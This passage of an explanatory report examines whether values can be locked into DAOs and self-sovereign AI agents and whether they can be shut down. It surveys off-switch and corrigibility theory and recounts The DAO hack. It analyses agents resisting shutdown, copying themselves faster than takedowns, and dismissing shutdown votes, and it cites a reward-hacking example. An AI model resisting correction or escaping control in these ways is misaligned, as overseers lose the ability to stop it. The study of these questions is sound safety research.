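# Can values be locked into autonomous decentralized organizations that nobody can shut down?

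## How organizations and AI agents can run without a controlling party

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, and its members usually govern it by voting with tradable tokens. The form became widely known in 2016 through an investment fund called The DAO, and DAOs have since run financial services worth billions of dollars. More recently, developers have begun to build AI agents on the same technology. They give a language model its own funds and cryptographic keys, aiming for a system without a controlling party, meaning a person or organization that can change, direct or stop it on its own authority.

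Both kinds of system raise two questions. Can founders fix a system's values so that nobody can change them later? If those values turn out to be wrong, can anybody still stop the system?

### Blockchains, smart contracts and governance tokens

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many independent computers, none of which can alter it alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, compares it to a bulletin board where people pin up messages, the computers agree on their order, and nobody can take a message down. Every reader sees the same record, so nobody can spend the same coin twice. Every valid message also gets onto the board eventually, even if some of the computers' operators want to keep it off, a property called censorship resistance. Operators have a financial reason to follow the rules, because they earn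 fees in the chain's own currency and, on many chains, lose a deposit if they cheat.

Most messages move assets from one account to another. Each account has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a transfer is valid only if it is signed with that key. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, likens the key to a bearer asset. Whoever has the key controls the account, much as whoever holds a banknote can spend it, and no bank can reverse the payment.

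A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds funds and runs as written when someone calls it. Every computer that validates the chain repeats the calculation and must reach the same result. This repetition makes the result hard to falsify but the computation expensive, so users pay a fee for each step and programmers keep contracts small. A contract can read only what is already on the chain, so a service called an oracle has to supply outside information, such as a share price or a football score.

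A DAO adds a governance token, whose holders vote on the organization's rules and spending, usually with one vote per token. Holders can often delegate their votes. Some DAOs have tried other weightings, such as counting votes by the square root of each holding, which gives small holders more say.

### One proposal from submission to execution

Uniswap, an exchange for crypto tokens that runs as a set of smart contracts, is a well-documented example. On November 10, 2025, the company Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation presented holders of its token, UNI, with a package of proposed changes (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025, *UNIfication*). The package would send part of the exchange's trading fees to the protocol, use that income to destroy UNI tokens, and immediately destroy another 100 million UNI from the treasury.

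Uniswap's *Governance Process*, in its April 2026 version, describes three phases. A proposal begins as a forum post, open for comment for at least seven days. It then goes to a five-day poll off the blockchain, where it needs 10 million UNI in favour. These two phases are customary, and the voting contract does not check that they happened. The binding phase starts when someone with at least 1 million UNI in delegated votes submits the proposal to that contract. The submission is a list of function calls, the exact instructions that other contracts will carry out if the vote passes. Voting opens two days later and lasts seven days.

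To pass, a proposal needs more votes for than against and a quorum, which is a minimum level of support or participation. Uniswap's quorum is 40 million UNI, or 4% of the supply under its rules, and only votes in favour count towards it. Other DAOs count differently. The ready-made contract code published by the company OpenZeppelin, for example, also counts abstentions by default.

The binding vote on UNIfication opened on December 19, according to the crypto news site The Block (2025). It closed on December 25 with more than 125 million UNI in favour, about three times the quorum, and 742 against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025).

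Before voting on Uniswap's *UNIfication Proposal*, some participants checked whether its function calls matched its written description. In the forum thread, the governance team of the research group L2BEAT reported that it had compared the calls with the published specification and found nothing to prevent it from supporting the proposal. Another reviewer noticed that the text named a person, Ben Jones, although the agreement recorded on the chain was with a company, DAO Jones LLC. The mismatch was small, but such checks matter because contracts carry out the submitted calls even if the text describes something different.

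A successful proposal then enters a timelock, a forced delay between approval and execution, which lasts at least two days at Uniswap. The delay gives members time to review the change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. In OpenZeppelin's version, the timelock is itself a contract that holds the organization's assets and makes the approved calls. At Uniswap, anyone can trigger execution once the delay is over, without an officer's signature.

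Many DAOs are less automatic than this and let people intervene. OpenZeppelin offers an optional "proposal guardian" who can cancel a proposal at any stage. Allen and colleagues report that many DAOs have a security council, a small group whose members can together overturn a vote if they suspect fraud or a takeover, and that treasuries are often held in shared wallets, where trusted signers must approve payments. UNIfication itself included a legally binding agreement between Uniswap Labs and the DAO, which no program could enforce. If the company broke it, the DAO would have to seek a remedy in court.

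### Who holds the power to upgrade

An immutable contract is one that nobody, including its authors, can change or remove, while an upgradeable contract has code that somebody can replace. In an upgradeable system, users usually call a small contract at a fixed address, which passes each call to a second contract containing the rules. An upgrade points the first contract at a new second one.

The power to upgrade a protocol can belong to a single developer with a key, a group of signers, or the token holders. Token holders have this power in Olympus, a lending and reserve-currency project. Olympus' *Proposal Lifecycle* says that executing a passed proposal upgrades the protocol. Rules that look permanent may therefore last only until the next successful vote or until the key changes hands.

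Designers can also fix most of a contract and leave one setting open. According to the Uniswap Foundation, the second version of the Uniswap exchange has its fee levels fixed in code, and voters can only turn the protocol's share on or off for all trading pools at once. The people who supply tokens for trading receive 0.3% of each trade when the share is off and 0.25% when it is on, with the other 0.05% going to the protocol. In the third version, voters can adjust the protocol's share pool by pool.

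### How builders put an AI agent on the same base

A self-sovereign agent is an AI agent that holds its own funds and keys and is meant to run without a controlling party. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how builders assemble one. Its core is a large language model that makes a plan, calls a tool, receives the result, and then plans again. The model runs on ordinary machines rather than on the blockchain, where every validating computer would have to repeat its enormous calculations. It interacts with the blockchain only through the transactions it signs.

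If the key is stored on a normal server, the server's owner can copy it and take the money. Builders therefore keep it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer chip meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The agent's software generates the key inside the TEE, so the person who launched the agent never sees it. The chip can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that lets outsiders confirm exactly which program is running.

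TEEs have known weaknesses. Allen and colleagues point out that manufacturers design them mainly to resist hostile software, so users must still trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Flaws in particular chips have also allowed secrets to leak. Whether anyone can reach the key therefore depends on the specific hardware and where it is kept.

The agent also has to pay for computing. It rents this with cryptocurrency, either from a cloud company or from a network whose members rent out their own hardware in return for tokens. Agents pay each other overwhelmingly in stablecoins, which are tokens that track the value of the dollar. Ordinary companies are therefore still involved at several points.

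| Part of the agent | Usual supplier | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A model company, through a paid account | Close the account or retire the model |
| Sealed chip | A chip maker | Vouch for a machine that is not what it seems |
| Computing | A cloud company or hardware owner | Switch off the machine |
| Money | A stablecoin issuer, such as Circle or Tether | Freeze the tokens |
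| Public voice | A social media platform | Suspend the account |

Builders can largely choose how much an agent depends on companies. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, doesn't need a model company's permission. Ether, the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has no issuer who could freeze it, though its price swings make budgeting harder.

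*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of an AI agent that runs without a controlling party. Such an agent works without real-time human oversight, earns enough to pay its own running costs, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts its behaviour as conditions change. The paper arranges these properties in four levels, which differ in how someone can still stop the agent.

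At Level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything, and ending the process or withdrawing the agent's credentials is enough. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs. In the notation of Qu and colleagues,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

where the left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and the right side is what it costs to run over the same period. It still lives on one host, though, and the host can end it however full its wallet is. At Level 3 the agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists as long as new copies appear faster than others can take them down:

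$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

At Level 4, an agent can also revise its own tools and tactics when platforms act against it. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. They classed early projects such as Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial attempts.

Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet automates an agent's payments without making the agent autonomous, although enthusiasts sometimes treat the wallet as the decisive step. "Autonomous" can mean that an agent acts on its own perception and learning, or that outsiders cannot tamper with it or turn it off. A wallet lets software make payments without a person approving each one. It provides neither kind of autonomy, and the operator can still shut down the server.

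### What "locked" and "shut down" can mean

People who say that a system's values are locked may mean that its code, its behaviour or its purpose stays the same. An immutable contract guarantees that the code stays the same, but behaviour can still change. In the second version of Uniswap, for example, one vote can change who receives the fees without changing the code. An upgrade that repairs a bug changes the code to preserve the purpose. The purpose can also be lost while the code stays the same, as when someone buys enough votes to spend the treasury on themselves, which is usually called governance capture.

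An attestation can establish which program ran, but not that the program will go on acting as its makers hoped, and this gap is wider when the program is a language model. Hu and colleagues trace an agent's behaviour to its standing instructions, stored memories and interactions with its surroundings, all on top of a model that does not change. Algithami notes that outputs can also vary between runs on identical input.

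Qu and colleagues analyse only agents that change their strategies but keep the developer's top-level goal, and they state that this is a modelling choice. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an agent whose purpose drifts after its owner dies. Its models are replaced, its memory fills up, and the market rewards whatever earns money, until after some years the written objective no longer describes what the agent does. The paper is speculative design, so it describes this risk carefully but doesn't show that it occurs.

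"Shut down" has four meanings that are easy to confuse.

- **Stopping one running copy.** This ends an agent that lives on a single host. It does nothing to a smart contract, which every validating computer runs, and little to an agent that copies itself quickly.
- **Freezing the funds.** Circle and Tether can freeze the stablecoins they issue, and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Their power covers only their own tokens.
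- **Cutting off supplies.** Model companies, hosts and oracles can refuse service, and websites can stop listing a contract. Hu and Fangting compare this to quarantine. In their account an agent without money is merely dormant, and anyone who tops up its wallet decades later can revive it, though this supposes that somebody has preserved its sealed memory and will still host it.
- **Changing the network underneath.** In a hard fork, a blockchain's users adopt new rules for the chain itself, and those who refuse may carry on the old chain separately. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to undo the losses of The DAO. A fork can reach an agent's accounts and contracts, but not a model running on a rented machine.

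A system can be unstoppable in one of these senses and fragile in another. For example, nobody can halt an immutable contract that holds Circle's stablecoins, but Circle can make those coins unusable.

There is much more evidence about DAOs than about self-sovereign agents. Ten years of DAO records document failed contracts that nobody could repair, takeovers with known prices, voter participation, and emergency halts that worked or came too late. The evidence on self-sovereign agents so far consists of interviews, observations of a few early projects, theoretical arguments, and laboratory experiments on whether trained values last. Courts have begun to rule on software without an operator, mostly in cases about smart contracts.

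The record of DAOs applies to AI agents only by analogy, and the analogy is strongest where the two share parts, such as keys, stablecoins and the blockchain. It is weaker on values, because anyone can read a public contract and predict what it will do with a given input, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its parameters. DAOs also have voters who can change their minds, and an agent may have no voters. The DAO record therefore suggests hypotheses about agents, and each needs to be tested on agents before anyone relies on it.

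## Theoretical arguments about fixed values and shutdown

Most theory about permanent values and reliable off switches concerns advanced AI in general, with little on blockchains. It is still useful here because it identifies what would have to be true for values to last and what would lead a capable agent to accept a shutdown. The two goals conflict. In the simplest models, the more certain an agent is of its values, the less reason it has to let anyone stop it.

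### The case that values can last

Writers define lock-in differently. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, reproduced in *What is lock-in*, requires that a single decision-making body, run by AI and with unchanging values, sit at the top of the world order. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for key aspects of the future that are almost impossible to change.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022, makes the most detailed case that lock-in is feasible. They define a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run fate was uncertain before some date and is much less uncertain afterwards. A rule that a DAO's voters could change, but almost certainly never will, is locked in under this definition but probably not under Ord's.

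The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It consists of three claims.

1. **Goals can be stored without loss.** Digital copies allow error correction. If a system keeps many copies and goes by the majority, the chance of a random error falls exponentially with the number of copies.
2. **Agents can carry the goals out faithfully.** AI systems could replace the human officials whose own wishes, ageing and deaths have changed past institutions.
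3. **An institution can prevent disruption.** If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

Forethought presents these as claims about what is feasible and says little about what is likely. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the first and third as solid and the second as less certain, because it cannot rule out every way in which an AI system's goals might drift. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays relied on the possibility of lock-in, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of that missing detail, although no one can test a claim about millions of years.

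The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He warns that whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives might lock in their own values for an extremely long time. He opposes this even for values that seem good today, because earlier generations would have locked in what we now regard as grave moral errors.

### The three conditions on a public blockchain

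A public blockchain meets the storage condition about as well as any system now running, because its many identical copies provide the redundancy that error correction needs. But it stores much less than the entire minds described in Forethought's paper, which would be either emulated human brains or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Centuries later, someone could start up a fresh copy of such a mind and ask it about a case the founders never considered. A smart contract has to be short, so it preserves the founders' exact instructions but not their reasons.

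The second condition, faithful execution, gives opposite results for contracts and AI agents. A contract cannot drift, because it learns nothing. An AI agent has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning may shift its goals. Forethought suggests several remedies:

- resetting agents often to a well-tested state
- having less-exposed copies supervise the working ones
- putting hard questions to many copies and taking the majority view
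- keeping agents away from information that makes their judgments diverge, even if this means halting progress in philosophy

All of these require a person or system with the authority to reset or overrule a working agent. A self-sovereign agent is meant to have no such overseer. Its builders could make several agents supervise one another, but the group would then control each member.

Competition makes the condition even harder to meet. Finnveden and his co-authors expect a lock-in project to face an easier version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One reason is that a dominant institution could ban rival systems, which would let it run slow and expensive checks on its own systems. A self-sovereign agent has to earn enough to cover its costs in an open market, where rivals can skip those checks.

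A blockchain clearly fails the third condition. Spreading copies around the world protects a system against earthquakes and broken machines, but not against people trying to stop it. Forethought deals with such people by assuming an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could watch everyone else as closely as necessary. A blockchain has no army, and the agents that use it depend on companies that answer to governments.

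DAOs also bring back a source of change that AI was supposed to remove, which is turnover among the people in control. The paper attributes some past political instability to succession, since new leaders often have different views from those they replace. A DAO's voters can change within hours, because anyone can become one by buying tokens.

A blockchain can therefore lock in code only for as long as people keep running the chain and don't agree to override it. Founders may not want stronger lock-in than this. Forethought notes that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Most DAOs attempt something similar by fixing a procedure for changing the rules while leaving the rules themselves open, so whoever controls the procedure can change the values.

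### Why no written rule covers every case

Preserving values perfectly is of little use if the founders wrote the wrong thing down. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that founders nearly always will in practice. They start from an economic ideal, the complete contingent contract, which is an enforceable agreement that specifies what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with those of the person who hired it, but economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write one.

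Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't say that the seller needn't deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer needn't pay if the peas arrive rotten, though both sides intend these exceptions. People leave such gaps because they can't imagine every circumstance, because thinking each one through takes more effort than it seems worth, and because no court could verify some of the facts that matter.

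Human contracts work anyway because courts, customs and shared expectations supply the terms that the parties left out. A smart contract for the peas would have much less of this support. It might release the $200 as soon as an oracle reported a delivery, whatever state the peas were in. The buyer could still sue the seller, if the buyer knew who the seller was, but the program could not take into account what the two had meant.

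Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same gaps in reward functions, which specify the outcomes an AI system should seek. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to try to win. Instead, the system scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

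Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately, either to renegotiate when they know more or to let a judge who will have better information decide. In a DAO, an upgrade vote allows renegotiation, and a security council can act as the judge. Founders who make a contract immutable give up both. The loss is small if the task is narrow and every relevant fact is already on the chain, as with a fixed trading fee, but it grows as the rules come to depend on outside facts or on words such as "fair" and "harmful".

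The stored minds described in *AGI and Lock-in* are a possible answer, since they could act as interpreters and fill gaps as they appeared. But an interpreter needs norms to decide how to fill a gap. If it uses the norms of its own day, the system's values change as society does, while if it keeps to the norms of the founding, the values stay fixed but fit the world less well each year. Either choice may be defensible, but no design can keep values fixed and also keep them suited to a changing world.

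### The off-switch game

If the written values will sometimes be wrong, it matters whether an agent that holds them will let someone intervene. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this in *The Off-Switch Game* with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

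Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2.$$

Suppose the robot defers to a human who knows exactly what the action is worth. The human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

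Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.4 \times (-20) \times e = 6 - 14e.$$

The robot does better to ask than to shut itself down only when the rate *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

That failure is safe only because this robot started out pessimistic about the action. In the following table, the payoffs are the same, but the robot is more confident that the action is good.

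| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the error rate is below | Robot's choice above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switch itself off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% | Act without asking |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | about 10% | Act without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | no error rate | Act without asking |

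In the last row, the robot is certain of its values. It gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and it loses something if the human ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot has a positive incentive to defer to a perfectly rational human if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, while a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to a human who might be wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to lock values into an agent and also keep an off switch, because an agent that treats its written values as beyond question has the least reason not to disable the switch.

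Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want is useless. The agent also sometimes knows better than the person it serves. The paper gives the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

Later work extended the result and found limits to it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the pattern of beliefs and human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything the robot sees. In that case, a robot with private information sometimes does best to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less. In *Off-Switching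 Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth objects that an agent might not value learning, or might be unsure whether the human's response would reveal what people want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further problem. In their game, the human is the only source of information about what is good. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

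### When the switch is a vote that somebody can buy

In a DAO, the "human" with a hand on the switch is usually a token vote. The original game has a single human with a single set of interests, but one of its results shows what happens when votes are for sale. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

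Here $\mu$ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and $\sigma^2$ measures its uncertainty. $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The key term, $\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}]$, measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as its value rises. If better actions are no more likely to win approval, this term is zero, and the robot never gains by deferring because the human's decision carries no information about the action's value.

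Vote buying weakens this link because the result then depends on what the buyer wants. It also changes when mistakes happen. The paper's model of an imperfect human makes most of its errors when little is at stake, while a vote buyer has the most reason to pay when there is a lot to take.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose honest voters are always right, but with probability *b* a buyer controls the vote and approves everything. Deferring is then worth 6 − 8*b*, which is better than switching off until *b* reaches 75%. If the bad outcome is instead the loss of the whole treasury, worth −200 rather than −20, deferring is worth 6 − 80*b* and is better than switching off only while *b* is below 7.5%. The larger prize also makes a purchase more likely, so *b* rises when the agent can tolerate less of it. The record of takeovers shows what votes have actually cost to buy or borrow.

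The agent's designer also has to decide whose interests the vote represents. If the agent serves whoever wins the vote, it will defer to a thief who has bought a majority. If it serves the original members, it has a reason to ignore any vote it believes was bought. That might save the treasury, but it would also let the agent decide which orders to obey. An agent that wanted to keep running could then dismiss an honest shutdown vote as corrupt.

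### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Other researchers try to build the willingness to accept correction into the agent's goals. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate their efforts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or report them, and it must preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

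"Corrigibility" questions whether uncertainty about values would be enough to make an agent accept correction. It describes an agent designed to learn what gives humans inner satisfaction and then maximise it. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what produces satisfaction, but not about whether the programmers were right to choose satisfaction as the goal.

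They then study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent picks whichever action has the highest expected score. The aim is to combine a function for normal work with one for shutting down, so that the agent

1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent the press,
3. has no incentive to cause the press,
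4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise does its normal work.

Adding the two functions together fails. Suppose finishing the work scores 10, shutting down scores 2, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent's expected score is 6, so it would give up as many as 4 points to make sure nobody presses the button. If shutting down scores 50 instead, the agent scores higher when the button is pressed, so it might misbehave on purpose to get someone to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough shutdown score always creates an incentive to prevent the press, and that a high enough score always creates an incentive to cause it.

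A cleverer scheme, called utility indifference, adds a compensating bonus so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. The agent shuts down on command and won't give up any of its score to influence whether the button is pressed. The first of the scheme's two flaws is that the agent also won't give up any of its score to make sure that its successors obey the button. This matters a great deal for a self-sovereign agent that survives by copying itself, because the original might shut down while its copies kept running.

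The second flaw is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, every outcome without a press is heads, so it values that plan at 10. It would therefore rather arrange its own shutdown on tails than just watch the toss.

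The paper concludes that none of its proposals meets all five conditions, and that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent with projects under way. For example, it is unclear whether an agent in charge of a building site should stop its heavy machinery at once, even if that endangers people nearby. An agent halfway through a series of loans and payments would face a similar question.

### Three theorems and the replies to them

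Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises a utility function. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves similar results from weaker assumptions. In this work, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as though it does, whether or not it has feelings.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, ranks its options consistently, favours better chances of outcomes it prefers, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

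An agent that didn't care whether it was shut down would be safe, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be indifferent. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts in either case. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer within runs of equal length, and can compare any two outcomes, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so cares whether someone presses the shutdown button.

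The third theorem is about patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. Under the theorem's assumptions, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to prevent shutdown, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. Thorstad points out that nobody in the first theorem has asked the agent to shut down. An agent should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on will do serious harm. An agent that gives some weight to human wishes may also care whether it has defied a request. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

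Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but argues that nobody could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still make threats, build a decoy button or recruit other agents, and it might overcome its aversion to tampering if it had enough to gain. Thorstad replies that an agent that is far from perfectly obedient can still stop when someone warns it of disaster. They therefore disagree mostly about what training produces, which only experiments on trained models can settle.

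On this point, self-sovereign agents look worse than the systems Thorstad has in mind. A shutdown request is good evidence only if the agent can tell who sent it and why. An agent that holds a lot of money and accepts messages from anyone will receive requests from rivals, pranksters and thieves as well as from people with real concerns, so it could reasonably ignore most of them.

Two proposals try to change what the agent wants. In one, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving an agent the final goal of being shut down and requiring it to do useful work to reach that goal. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than do harm. The agent might threaten people to make them shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

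Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that the agent can compare any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between futures of the same length, so it would have no reason to prolong or shorten its own operation. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one game, an agent can collect a second coin if it first presses a button that extends play from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent of Thornley's kind chooses at random between the short and long games, however many extra coins the long one offers.

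Neutrality about how long it runs would be an even greater drawback in a self-sovereign agent. Its builders want it to keep earning and paying its host, but a neutral agent would have no reason to do either for the sake of survival. Developers could build a neutral agent, but the market would favour ones that try to keep running.

### What the models leave out

All these models simplify the people involved. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, and acknowledges that this is false. A DAO exists largely because its members want different things and need a way to decide, and none of the theorems here establish which members should control the shutdown switch.

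The models also usually include only the agent and its overseer. In practice, an agent's suppliers can cut it off, whatever it prefers. An incentive to resist shutdown is dangerous only if the agent can act on it. Most of the models cover a single decision or a few steps, while an agent with its own funds may make thousands of decisions and learn from each one.

Models of the shutdown problem also differ in the actions they allow the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human, and notes that the standard version lets the agent block or cause a shutdown but not defer by asking the human. Some of the pessimism in the shutdown theorems may come from that omission, since the good outcome in the off-switch game depends on the agent being able to defer.

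Finally, the theorems apply only to things that have preferences. An immutable contract has none, so it doesn't resist shutdown, and no change to its incentives would make it easier to stop. If nobody can halt it, that is because its developers didn't include a way to do so.

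## Cases of unchangeable code that failed: The DAO, Parity and Liquity

When nobody can readily change a contract, its mistakes stay in force until people find a way around them. Three cases on Ethereum ended differently. In 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, and Ethereum's users changed the blockchain to return the money. In 2017 a stranger disabled hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity Technologies, and the users declined to change the blockchain to restore them. In 2025 the makers of Liquity V2, a lending system, learned of a flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. They could not repair or stop the system, so they asked users to withdraw their money.

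### A fund whose terms gave the code the last word

The DAO's founders designed it as a venture-capital fund without managers. Anyone could send ether to its contracts, receive DAO tokens in return and vote on which projects to finance. The sale opened on April 30, 2016, and within four weeks it raised 11.5 million ether, then worth about $150 million. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) put this at 16% of all the ether in existence and called the sale the largest crowdfunding event in history.

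The fund had no legal form or officers and did not check who its investors were. Its terms of service referred readers to the contract code, said that plain-language explanations were for education only, and ruled out any obligations or guarantees "beyond those set forth in The DAO's code". Hinkes (2021), in *The Limits of Code Deference*, quotes these terms but adds that The DAO's other statements contradicted them in places, and that investors never had to click on an agreement. Still, it was clear enough that the founders intended the code to prevail over any description that conflicted with it, which in contract theory amounts to declaring an incomplete contract complete.

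The DAO was not strictly immutable, because members could vote to move the money into a new contract. Some critics wanted them to do that before they financed anything. Mark and colleagues had found that the rules gave investors reasons to vote strategically instead of revealing what they thought of a proposal. In *Proposal #5* on The DAO's wiki, ChristophM (2016) asked for a halt to all proposals until an upgrade had fixed the worst problems with voting and with "splitting", the procedure for leaving the fund.

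The flaw that emptied the fund was also public beforehand. In early June, programmers pointed out a mistake in the way many Ethereum contracts paid out money. On June 12 Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's framework, announced corrected software and recommended that the fund switch to it. CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* reported that Slock.it's founder, Stephan Tual, nevertheless wrote that the problem was not putting "any DAO funds at risk today". The members had not yet approved the fix when the attacker struck five days after the announcement.

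### Twenty-seven days to respond

On June 17 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, or nearly a third of the fund. The function that paid departing members could start again before it had finished, so it paid the same claim many times. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), Sirer says the attacker held 5% of all ether and another 10% was still at risk.

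An open letter soon appeared, supposedly from the attacker. Its writer described the flaw as a feature that rewarded splitting, and claimed the ether "rightfully", according to Fortune (2016). Genuine or not, the letter was awkward for anyone who had taken the terms of service seriously, because investors had accepted that the code defined the deal, and the code had released the ether to the attacker.

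The attacker could not spend the money yet. It sat in a "child DAO", a new fund created by a split, and the rules blocked withdrawals for about 27 days while the child's creation window was open. The delay was in effect a timelock that gave everyone else time to respond. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, explained the delay that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016) and proposed using it for a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules that takes effect once most miners enforce it. Miners, the operators who added new blocks to Ethereum at the time, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children.

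Developers released the necessary software a week later and left the decision to the miners, who would signal their choice before a set block about six days away. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that miners who did nothing counted as voting against the freeze. The freeze would also have trapped members who had split off for legitimate reasons, so the developers proposed a second patch to let them out.

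The plan lasted four days. Researchers writing on the blog Hacking Distributed found that the soft fork would expose the network to a new attack that forced miners to run computations nobody paid for. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem on the Ethereum Foundation's blog and pointed out that miners could avoid it by voting the soft fork down.

### A hard fork after a poll with 5.5% turnout

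The soft fork would have blocked the attacker while letting a few approved accounts collect the ether and return it. Supporters of a rescue turned to a hard fork after that plan was abandoned, and users had to adopt it before the attacker could move the ether out of reach.

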